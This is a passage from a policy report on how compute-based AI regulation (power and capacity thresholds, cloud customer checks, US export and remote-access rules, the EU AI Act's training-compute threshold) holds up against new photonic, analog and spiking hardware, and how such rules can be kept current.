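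Another option is to set the threshold in computing capacity, as Executive Order 14110 did for large clusters before its revocation. Ansari gives the limits as $10^{20}$ operations per second and a network speed of 100 gigabits per second. About 101,000 H100s reach the first limit at their peak 16-bit speed, using roughly 130 megawatts. With hardware ten times as efficient, a cluster of the same capacity would need only 13 megawatts, and the order would still have covered it. But the owner has to know how many operations per second the cluster can perform, and there is no agreed way to count them for analog and spiking chips. Requiring registration of any site that exceeds either a power limit or a capacity limit would catch some sites that one limit alone would miss.

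The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a far lower capacity limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The proposal would also ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations and five years to reach $10^{24}$, so the limit would make secret violations of the ban very slow. But 16 H100s need only about 20 kilowatts, which is too little for any power threshold to detect, and the proposal relies mainly on tracking chips. It would therefore need a conversion to H100-equivalents for every new kind of chip.

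Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Read literally, the import rule would not cover photonic processors. The power figures would include the electricity those processors used, but not how much computing they did with it. If the import rule covered all accelerators, a regulator could compare the two reports to find unusually efficient sites, which are the ones it would most want to know about.

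### Checking cloud customers

Most AI developers rent computing power, so governments can also put duties like those of banks on the companies that rent it out. A cloud provider has to find out who the customer is, who owns and runs the customer's company, and what the customer plans to do with the computing power, none of which depends on the type of chip. Executive Order 14110 required identity checks of this kind on foreign customers of US providers.

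Providers also record the type of accelerator, the number of hours and the power used for billing. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. The providers would not need to look at the customer's data or code.

A warning threshold set in chip-hours assumes a particular chip speed. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour, so a run of $10^{25}$ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours. A provider might set its warning at half that, 3.5 million hours. If a new chip is ten times as fast, the run takes only 700,000 hours and never triggers the warning. The provider would need a separate conversion from hours to operations for each kind of chip. It could also use the customer's bill as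 a rough check, though cheaper hardware would make that less sensitive too.

On any hardware, a customer can avoid the warning by splitting the work among providers. A customer who buys 1.4 million H100-hours from each of five providers reaches the same total, but each provider sees only a fifth of it. To catch this, providers would have to share their totals with each other or with a regulator. A developer that owns its hardware has no provider to check it.

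Customer checks also depend on follow-up. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company with facilities in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 over possible export violations, asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and later checked the company in person. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The in-person check would have worked for any kind of chip, but the sales records were available because one large American seller had kept them, which a new photonic company might not do.

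### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States now has a rule that combines a site-level threshold with customer checks. BIS published it as an interim final rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced US chips had apparently been allowed to rent time on them in Southeast Asia.

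National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes the rule and explains it in detail. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will review applications case by case.

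A limit of 12 million TPP across all chips equals about 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The H100s would need about 1 megawatt, so this limit is roughly ten times as strict as the 10-megawatt figure in BIS's earlier guidance. Five racks of 72 B200s each would exceed the TPP limit while needing little more than half a megawatt. Unlike a power limit, the TPP limit does not allow more computing capacity as GPUs become more efficient.

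Several parts of the rule make it harder to evade. The threshold applies to linked data centers as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among connected buildings. An exporter must obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data center refuses, the rule presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a data center whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) states that the licensing duty continues after delivery, so an operator that later starts serving such companies above the threshold also needs a license.

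The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because their chips were never exported. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. And it permits a fair amount of training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s perform $10^{25}$ operations in about 13 months. A Chinese company could rent that many without exceeding the limit if no other covered company used the same site. It would also have to use no more than half of the site's capacity, because BIS says an older control already applies to sites where a covered company is the main user.

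The remote-access rule is also legally uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted whether it already had that power. If a court agreed with the earlier advice, the rule could fail without any change in hardware.

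### Why the remote-access rule still depends on the chip

The new rule does not mention GPUs, but it requires a license only for items that US export law already classifies as advanced. The Chip Security Act uses largely the same categories, although Morrison Foerster notes that the rule leaves out high-bandwidth memory. A data center whose chips all fall outside those categories can therefore exceed 12 million TPP many times over without anyone needing a license.

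Lightmatter's photonic processor has a TPP of about 1,050, too low to be a covered chip. A data center with 100,000 of them would have an aggregate TPP of about 105 million, almost nine times the limit and equal to about 6,600 H100s. An exporter could supply all of them for a Chinese customer's use without a license under this rule. If the site also had some H100s, BIS might count the photonic processors toward the total, but only the H100s would need the license. Building a data center this way is unattractive today because the processors alone would draw about 8 megawatts. The gap would matter more if someone made a small photonic chip that used much less power.

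The classification is fairly broad because it depends on performance. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that even an ordinary CPU would need a license if it passed the thresholds, although BIS did not list CPUs among the chips it had in mind.

Some new chips would also fall under a separate US presumption that certain logic chips made with advanced manufacturing processes belong in 3A090 and are meant for data centers, unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer has not been through US approval, depending on where the designer and its parent company are. A start-up's in-memory chip made on an advanced process might therefore be covered before anyone measured its performance.

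The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients that have an American headquarters or parent. Exporters who use the exception must file monthly reports covering the product, its TPP, the quantity, the parties and the final destination (National Law Review, 2026). These reports could become a useful register of chips in those countries, but the register would omit any accelerator outside the export categories.

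### Counting training compute from the model

The EU's AI Act applies its compute threshold to the model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

One way starts from the hardware. If $n$ chips run for $t$ seconds with a peak speed of $R$ operations per second, and they reach a fraction $u$ of that peak on average, the total is

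$$C = n\,t\,R\,u.$$

The other starts from the model. For a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the rule of thumb of six operations gives

$$C \approx 6PD.$$

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The second formula gives

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25},$$

which is above the threshold. If the developer used 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed, training took about 35 days, or 8.4 million H100-hours, and the first formula gives the same total.

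Now suppose the developer trains the same model on chips ten times as fast, so the run takes 840,000 chip-hours. A regulator who converted those hours at the H100's speed would get $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations and conclude that the Act's presumption did not apply. The regulator could correct the mistake by measuring the new chip, but for an analog chip it may be unclear what to measure. Calculating operations from the model's parameters and training tokens avoids the problem, because those numbers are the same on any hardware.

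The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models let developers estimate training compute from either hardware use or the model's architecture. This makes the EU threshold fairly robust to a change of chip, since a developer with unusual hardware can use the architecture method and a regulator can ask for it.

The first method is still worth keeping, because each method can be used to check the other. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them. Suppose the developer in the example claims to have used only 7 trillion tokens. The model formula then gives $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the threshold. But the 8.4 million H100-hours would match that figure only if the chips had run at 28 percent of their peak speed instead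 of 40 percent, which is low enough to justify some questions. On a new kind of chip, inspectors would not know what fraction of peak speed was normal, so the false claim would be harder to spot.

### Where the model formula fails

The factor of six holds for an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. Other designs need other factors, and some have no fixed factor.

The formula is easy to apply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, the developer should put 50 billion into the formula. With 10 trillion tokens, that gives $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Using all the parameters would give $6 \times 10^{25}$ and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

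A new training method could also change the factor. The simulated photonic chip that learned through small random changes to its settings needed 16 forward passes per step. At two operations per parameter for each pass, the factor would be 32, and a regulator who used six would underestimate the run's compute more than fivefold.

Reinforcement learning requires a separate term for the compute used to generate the model's attempts. If the 200-billion-parameter model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains on a tenth of them, generation takes $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations and training takes $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. The AI Act's recitals include the generation of synthetic data in training compute, so there is a good case for counting both. A developer that generates the attempts on photonic chips and trains on GPUs can still add the two terms if it records all the tokens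 it generates, not only those it trains on.

The formula may not work at all for spiking networks, because processing two datasets of equal size can take very different amounts of computation. A regulator could count pulses instead, but no one knows how many pulses correspond to the level of capability the EU had in mind when it set its threshold at $10^{25}$ operations.

Systems that never stop learning cause a different problem, because $D$ keeps growing. Suppose a 200-billion-parameter model takes $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train before release and then learns from 1 billion tokens of user data a day. Each day adds $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so the model crosses the threshold after about four and a half years, or after 17 days if it learns from 100 billion tokens a day. The developer makes no decision on the day of crossing that would prompt a new risk assessment. A regulator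 could require assessments at fixed intervals, or whenever the total number of operations had grown by a certain percentage since the last assessment.

To fix these problems, regulators need a definition of the work to count. Changing the number in the law would not fix any of them, though regulators will need the power to change it for other reasons.

### Testing what the model can do

Regulators could test models directly for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, instead of counting operations. The results do not depend on how developers trained the model. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release by agreement with developers. Ansari notes that this voluntary approach avoids thresholds that go out of date, but it works only while developers keep taking part.

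Tests can begin only after a model has been trained, and a thief could copy its weights before then. Compute thresholds let a regulator act earlier, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run while planning it. Tests also require access to the model, so they cannot cover one that its developer keeps secret.

Tests of a model also depend on hardware, because hardware affects the price of running the model. Suppose testers give a model 300 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts would fail all 300 about 5 percent of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero. If the true rate were just under 1 percent, a user who could afford 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at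 least once. If new hardware made inference ten times cheaper, many more users could afford 100 attempts. Testers would need to make more attempts as prices fell, and a result from the year of release could later understate the risk.

A model that learns during use can change after testing. If a developer tests the model on GPUs and then runs it on analog chips, small differences in its outputs might also matter for tasks near the limit of its abilities. A careful regulator would test the version that customers use, on the hardware that runs it.

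### Rules for large companies

A rule can also apply to companies based on their revenue or research spending. California's 2025 law on frontier AI combines revenue with compute. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenues above \$500 million. A rule based on spending alone would not need to define an operation, and a company's accounts would look much the same whether it bought GPUs or photonic processors.

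Regulating companies by how much they spend on AI research works well if the danger comes from the most advanced models and the richest companies keep building them. It also lets a regulator examine how a company protects its models and handles incidents, which matters for every model the company makes. But a small developer may be able to train a dangerous model, and the price of doing so falls as hardware improves. The treaty proposal puts the price of 16 H100s at about \$500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 of them would cost about \$310 million. At a tenth of the price per operation, the same capacity would cost \$31 million. Neither purchase alone would bring a company under a law that covered those spending more than \$1 billion a year on AI research, and far more organizations could afford the second.

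Secret developers are a harder problem. A government laboratory may have no revenue, and a company can hide a project in a subsidiary or pay for it through someone else. The November rule is meant to address this for foreign customers by taking into account ultimate parents and indirect ownership and control. That makes it less dependent on hardware than its TPP threshold suggests, but owners can change the structure faster than officials can trace it.

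Revenue and spending are better for deciding which companies need close supervision than for finding every dangerous project. A law can keep the compute threshold as an alternative test, so that it also covers smaller developers that exceed the threshold. California's law instead requires a developer to meet both tests.

### Site, cloud and model rules in the three cases

In the inference-only case, a power threshold would still cover frontier training sites, and the EU threshold would work if developers counted the tokens generated on every kind of chip. Sites that only ran models could fall below the power limit. Customer checks would then be the main way to learn who was using a lot of inference, but they would not apply to developers who owned their chips. The remote-access rule might not cover the new inference chips if each one had a low TPP, even if a Chinese company rented thousands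 of them.

In the tenfold case, a 10-megawatt threshold would still cover the largest training sites, which would draw about 95 megawatts, but it would miss sites with up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A regulator would do better to add a threshold for computing capacity than to lower the power threshold until every hospital had to register. Hardware totaling 12 million TPP, the amount in the remote-access rule, would need only about 100 kilowatts, so officials could enforce that rule only through sales records and customer checks. The presumption about chips from advanced factories would bring many of the new chips under the rule, which is an advantage of this case over the next one. The EU's method of counting training compute from the model would need no change for an ordinary transformer.

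In the hundredfold case, a 10-megawatt threshold would miss even a site with the computing capacity of today's largest. Owners could run powerful systems in ordinary buildings and would have less need to rent from a cloud provider that checks its customers. The remote-access rule might not cover the chips, since they would come from older factories and perhaps from countries that do not follow US export law. The EU threshold would still define which models the law covers, but inspectors would have little independent evidence to check a developer's figures against. Company rules and capability tests would continue to work for established developers who cooperated. Governments would have to rely on employees to report a new company that kept its model to itself.

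## Keeping the rules up to date as hardware changes

A government can close many of these gaps by adding a conversion factor, lowering a power limit or rewriting a definition. It must act before developers have bought much of the new hardware, because a rule on chip sales does not apply to chips that companies have already sold. US officials have rewritten their chip controls several times since 2022, which gives some idea of how long such changes take.

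### How long gaps in the US chip controls stayed open

The October 2022 controls applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a link speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. A month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing performance but a link speed of only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100. In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on link speed and added limits on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area.

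Nvidia then reduced arithmetic performance instead. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, just under 2,400, one of the new limits. That is 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but the H20 has faster memory, so it runs trained models well.

| Chip | Rule it fitted under | Time until the chip appeared | Time the gap then stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | 1 month | 11 months |
| H20 | October 2023 | 4 months | 14 months |

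Both times, Nvidia gave up something the rule measured and kept something it didn't. The January 2026 licensing rule does limit memory bandwidth, but that limit cannot restrict in-memory chips. A limit on performance density would do little to restrict photonic hardware either. The four cores of Lightmatter's processor cover 1,400 square millimeters. If officials counted all of that area, the processor's performance density would be 0.75, compared with about 19 for the H100.

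An 11-month gap matters because 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed can finish 11 consecutive training runs of $10^{25}$ operations in that time.

The government can act much faster once its leaders have decided what to do. According to Mondaq (2026), the January 2026 rule essentially codified what the Trump administration had said on social media in December, and it took effect two days after its release. The November 2026 rule on remote access took effect on the day of publication. The long delays in 2023 and 2025 therefore probably came from recognizing the problem and agreeing on a response, not from drafting the text. The government can also loosen controls quickly. Nine months after stopping exports of the H20, it opened a route for exporting the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times as high.

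### A procedure for horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of a change that could matter later. For compute governance, it would mean looking for evidence that a new kind of hardware is about to invalidate an assumption behind a rule. The search is useful only if officials have agreed beforehand which findings require them to act.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their controls at least once a year, including the lists of technologies, the thresholds and the methods for detecting violations. Their model is a US program for dangerous germs and toxins, whose managers must review its list at least every two years. A yearly review is a sensible minimum, but if a chip came out just after one review, the next would be 12 months away. If changing the rule took another six months, the gap would last 18 months, longer than either of the Nvidia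 gaps.

Regulators could avoid that wait by also starting a review whenever one of a few measurable events occurs. The triggers suggested below are based on the evidence about training, detection and efficiency.

| What to watch | Who would see it early | What would trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| Training on new hardware | Scientific advisers | A physical system trains an ordinary transformer with $10^{20}$ operations and matches the loss of a digital one |
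| Orders | Factories, packaging companies, cloud providers | Orders for an accelerator outside the rules reach 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Power savings | Independent laboratories | A whole site does three times as much work per watt as the best GPU sites |
| Designs near a limit | Export officials | A data-center chip comes within 10 percent of a limit |

The first trigger is the convincing training result described earlier. The second trigger is based on the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to start failing. Orders for about 150,000 of Lightmatter's processors would set it off. If capacity then tripled every year, regulators would have about two years before capacity reached 100,000 H100-equivalents.

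A threefold gain in work per watt is almost four years of ordinary progress at the rate Pilz and colleagues measured for leading clusters. A trigger set at that level would give regulators notice well before a tenfold gain. The laboratory should measure the whole site, including the network and cooling. The last trigger would have applied to the H20, which was about 1 percent below the limit.

Officials already collect some of the necessary data. Mondaq reports that companies applying to export chips to China under the January 2026 rule must state each chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory capacity and peak power, and explain any changes to the specifications. TPP divided by peak power, a simple measure of efficiency, is about 23 per watt for the H100, 36 for the B200 and 13 for Lightmatter's processor. An official who plotted this ratio every few months would notice a new design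 well above the trend. But the data will not include chips that are too weak to need a license or that their designers never export, so regulators would have to ask makers of new accelerators to report these figures too.

The people who watch for triggers should be able to start a review but not change the rule. Once a review starts, the agency in charge could have, say, 90 days to propose a change or publish its reasons for leaving the rule alone. Sastry and colleagues list safeguards that would fit here, including public comment, advisory boards, public reports and the chance to challenge a decision in court. They also acknowledge that regulators need some flexibility because the technology changes fast.

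Some updates can be made automatic. If a law set its power threshold at $10/g$ megawatts, where $g$ is the efficiency of current hardware relative to the H100, a laboratory could publish $g$ every year and the threshold would adjust accordingly. If efficiency kept growing at its past rate of 1.34-fold a year, the threshold would fall to 2.3 megawatts after five years. A formula like this cannot help when the unit of measurement stops making sense, as a count of operations might on a spiking chip.

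### What the EU can change, and what it has done

*Article 51* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and lists "increased hardware efficiency" as one possible reason. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it can adopt without passing a new law. Under *Article 97*, it must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If both say early that they will not object, the change can take effect sooner.

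The Commission has so far been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which relies on a press account of an internal note. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still $10^{25}$ in the official text of July 27, 2026. According to Ansari, frontier training compute doubles about every six months, so the largest runs would have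 grown about fourfold between July 2025 and July 2026.

The people asking for a change mostly want a higher threshold. France and Germany hoped to reduce the burden on local companies, and Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to $10^{26}$ and review it periodically. Raising it makes sense if the threshold is meant to pick out the few most advanced models. But if a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations can help someone build a weapon, it does not become safer when more companies can afford to train one. A regulator worried about that danger should keep the threshold where it is, or lower it if better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

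The Commission can also classify an individual model as a systemic risk without changing the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The criteria, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, let it judge training compute by cost, time or energy use instead of operations. This could help with a spiking model whose operations nobody can count. But energy use would be a misleading measure, because a model trained on hardware ten times as efficient would appear to have used a tenth of the compute it actually did.

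It is less clear whether a delegated act could replace operations with another unit, since the power covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators. A full amendment, if one were needed, would probably take longer. The first substantive amendment of the AI Act was proposed on November 19, 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, and entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Eight months is probably fast for an EU law. Lawmakers had a reason to hurry, because some of the obligations they were postponing would otherwise have started on August 2.

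### Other powers to update the rules

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, so the process has not yet been tested. The legislature has to pass any change.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the US government to keep looking for emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Before controlling one, officials must ask for public comment and consider whether other countries are developing it, whether a control would work and how it would affect American research. In November 2018 the Commerce Department published a list of technologies it was considering, which included "memory-centric logic". It was therefore considering in-memory chips years before they were of any use in frontier AI. Current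 controls reach such chips through the performance limits for AI chips.

Countries can also agree on shared export control lists. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. They usually revise the lists once a year. Every member has to agree to the changes, and the members include Russia but not China, so the group is badly suited to a quick decision about AI chips. But its list has long included optical and neural computers, whatever their performance, and the US control list has a matching entry. A photonic accelerator might therefore need a license for export to China even if its TPP is too low for the AI chip controls. The November 2026 rule on remote access does not use that entry.

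| Power | Evidence officials need | Time to change the rule | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The threshold no longer reflects the state of the art | Usually 3 to 6 months after adoption | No change to the threshold |
| California's yearly review | A report on new developments | However long the legislature takes | First report not yet due |
| US process for emerging technologies | National security need, foreign development, effect on research | No fixed time | In-memory logic listed as a candidate in 2018 |
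| US chip controls | A national security judgment | As little as a day once officials decide | Several revisions since 2022, in both directions |
| Wassenaar lists | Agreement of all members | About a year or more | Entry for optical and neural computers |

An American agency can act the fastest and faces the fewest checks. It can change a definition before most companies have heard of the proposal. California and the Wassenaar countries cannot act quickly even when the evidence is clear. The EU's delegated acts fall in between, and the slow step there has been the Commission's decision to act.

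### Revising a treaty

Treaties are usually harder to change than national rules. Countries have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they adapt through conferences every five years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a quicker method. The agreement's technical body could propose new definitions, and the body's director could immediately change the compute thresholds or the size of the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored if waiting would be dangerous. Such a change would expire after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could veto it. All members would also meet every three years to review the agreement, though the proposal says this interval may need to be shorter.

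The director's emergency power would allow action at least as quickly as the US government acts with its chip controls, but it does not cover the draft's definition of advanced chips. The draft treats AI chips as a kind of advanced chip, and it defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometer process or a finer one. A photonic or analog chip from an older factory could fall outside that definition. To change it, the technical body would have to use the ordinary procedure, in which both countries have a veto. A broader clause on networked clusters might still cover the hardware, but the countries would be arguing about what the clause means while someone was installing the chips.

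Parts of the draft are more robust. The draft counts operations either in their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the chip uses, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower the count by choosing a convenient format. It also limits clusters by both memory and speed, so a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory needs monitoring even if it does little arithmetic. The memory limit would cover a large digital in-memory system whose speed was in dispute, but probably not a photonic system that stored most of its data elsewhere.

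The proposal would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on new ways to make them, because a more efficient data center is easier to hide. The technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. The proposal estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while the most relevant hardware companies have about a million employees. It therefore suggests monitoring chip companies instead of individual engineers, who could not easily make advanced chips on their own. That reasoning is weaker for photonic chips, since a small university team can order them from a commercial factory.

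### Whether on-chip checks could be ready in time

A change in the law may take only a day, but a new security function has to be designed, tested and manufactured. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take about 4 more years for enough chips to have them. The total is 5.5 to 8 years.

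The draft superintelligence agreement uses different figures from the same source. It allows 2 to 5 years to develop a mechanism that can resist secret cheating by a capable government, though less secure versions might be ready within months. Waiting for new chips to replace old ones would again add about 4 years, for a total of 6 to 9. Its estimate for fitting devices to existing chips is more optimistic. This could take 1 to 2 years if governments already knew where the chips were, which would cut the total to 3 to 7 years.

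New hardware has an advantage here, because there are no old chips to replace. If the mechanism is ready before the first large shipments, every chip can have it. Suppose it takes $V$ years to get from a convincing prototype to large shipments, and regulators need $s$ years to notice the prototype, $r$ years to make a rule and $d$ years for companies to develop the mechanism. They will be in time if

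$$s + r + d \le V.$$

If noticing takes a year and the rule takes six months, $V$ must be at least 3 years when development takes 18 months, and at least 5.5 years when development takes 4 years.

The history of Google's TPU suggests that $V$ could be shorter than that. Google designed, built and installed its first TPU, which could run trained models but not train new ones, in about 15 months. That is less than even the shortest estimate for developing the mechanism. But TPUs took about a decade to make up a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity. A regulator could therefore miss the first shipments of a new chip and still cover most of the chips that companies eventually install.

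Suppose companies ship 1,000 chips in the first year, 2,000 in the second, 4,000 in the third and 8,000 in the fourth, and the mechanism arrives two years late. By the end of the fourth year, 3,000 of the 15,000 chips, or 20 percent, lack the mechanism. That may be acceptable for finding out how much AI computing a country has. It would be much worse for a ban on secret training if the 3,000 chips were enough to train a dangerous model.

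Regulators can also save time by starting with attestation and location checks, which existing security controllers can already handle. They could ask for the controller in the first commercial version at little cost, and makers could connect a meter for analog arithmetic to it in later versions.

### The costs of acting early

Early rules can burden research that turns out to be harmless. Nokia's photonic training chip has 24 weights, and most of the other experimental hardware is also far too small to train a dangerous model. The draft treaty's restrictions on efficient chip design, read literally, could cover nearly all of this work, some of which may be most useful outside AI, in sensors or medical devices. Requiring companies to report large sales, and limiting those sales only if a review found a specific danger, would be more proportionate. These sales rules would be a poor substitute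 for research limits if one published design let many factories make powerful chips at once, but no current experiment is close to producing such a design.

Sastry and colleagues point out that an outdated control can be too strict as well as too loose. It is too strict, for example, when anyone can buy the controlled item on the open market. A US tariff from January 2026 could quickly develop either problem. Mondaq reports that it applies to chips in two narrow performance ranges, one of which is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, so a slightly faster successor could escape the tariff. The tariff also exempts chips for US data centers, which it defines as sites with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. A company whose efficient equipment kept a site below 100 megawatts would lose that exemption.

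Giving officials wide discretion makes planning harder for chipmakers. Between October 2022 and November 2026, the US government made at least five major changes to its controls on AI chips, or about one a year. Designing a chip can take more than a year, so a company may finish one that the rules no longer allow it to sell. Publishing the triggers and formulas in advance would reduce this uncertainty. But advance notice lets buyers stockpile chips before a new limit takes effect, so an agency might announce the conditions for a review without promising a long delay before the new rule applies.

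The agencies also need people who understand the hardware. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its power to demand access to frontier models. Their main job is to examine models, and few of them are likely to know how to test an analog accelerator. The US Commerce Department was due to receive at least \$10 million for enforcing its AI chip controls in the 2026 fiscal year, but checking where chips end up takes different skills from judging a new design.

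Outside laboratories could do much of the testing, as they already do under the January 2026 export rule. They would still need an agreed method for measuring photonic and analog chips, and it would be better to develop one now than during a dispute over a shipment. A small group of specialists could run the same tests on each new design and tell regulators which results matter. Many of them would probably come from the companies that make the hardware, so the agency would have to publish their financial interests and get a second opinion on important decisions.

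### Updating the rules in the three cases

In the inference-only case, the rules on training chips could stay as they are. Regulators would mainly need to add the new chips to sales reports and cloud records. They might have little time, since the first TPU shows how quickly a large company can install an inference chip. On-chip meters would probably come too late for the first versions, but existing security controllers could be ready. The Commission could use its guidelines to tell developers how to count attempts generated on new hardware, without waiting for a delegated act.

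The tenfold case gives regulators the best chance of acting in time. A few leading-edge manufacturers would see the orders before the chips shipped, and a review triggered at 10,000 H100-equivalents could start while the hardware was still rare. If the chips had a clear TPP, the US government could change its limits within days. Analog chips would first need an agreed unit of performance. The largest risk would be a repeat of the past gaps, with companies selling many weak chips for a year or more while officials decided how to count them together.

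In the hundredfold case, many small companies could sell the hardware without any single order being large enough to attract attention. Regulators would have to act on laboratory results and collect sales reports from new firms before much of a market existed. No single country could regulate every maker, and a veto could stall a treaty that included China. Governments would therefore need to agree on the definition of an AI chip, and on a quick way to change it, before the new factories opened.
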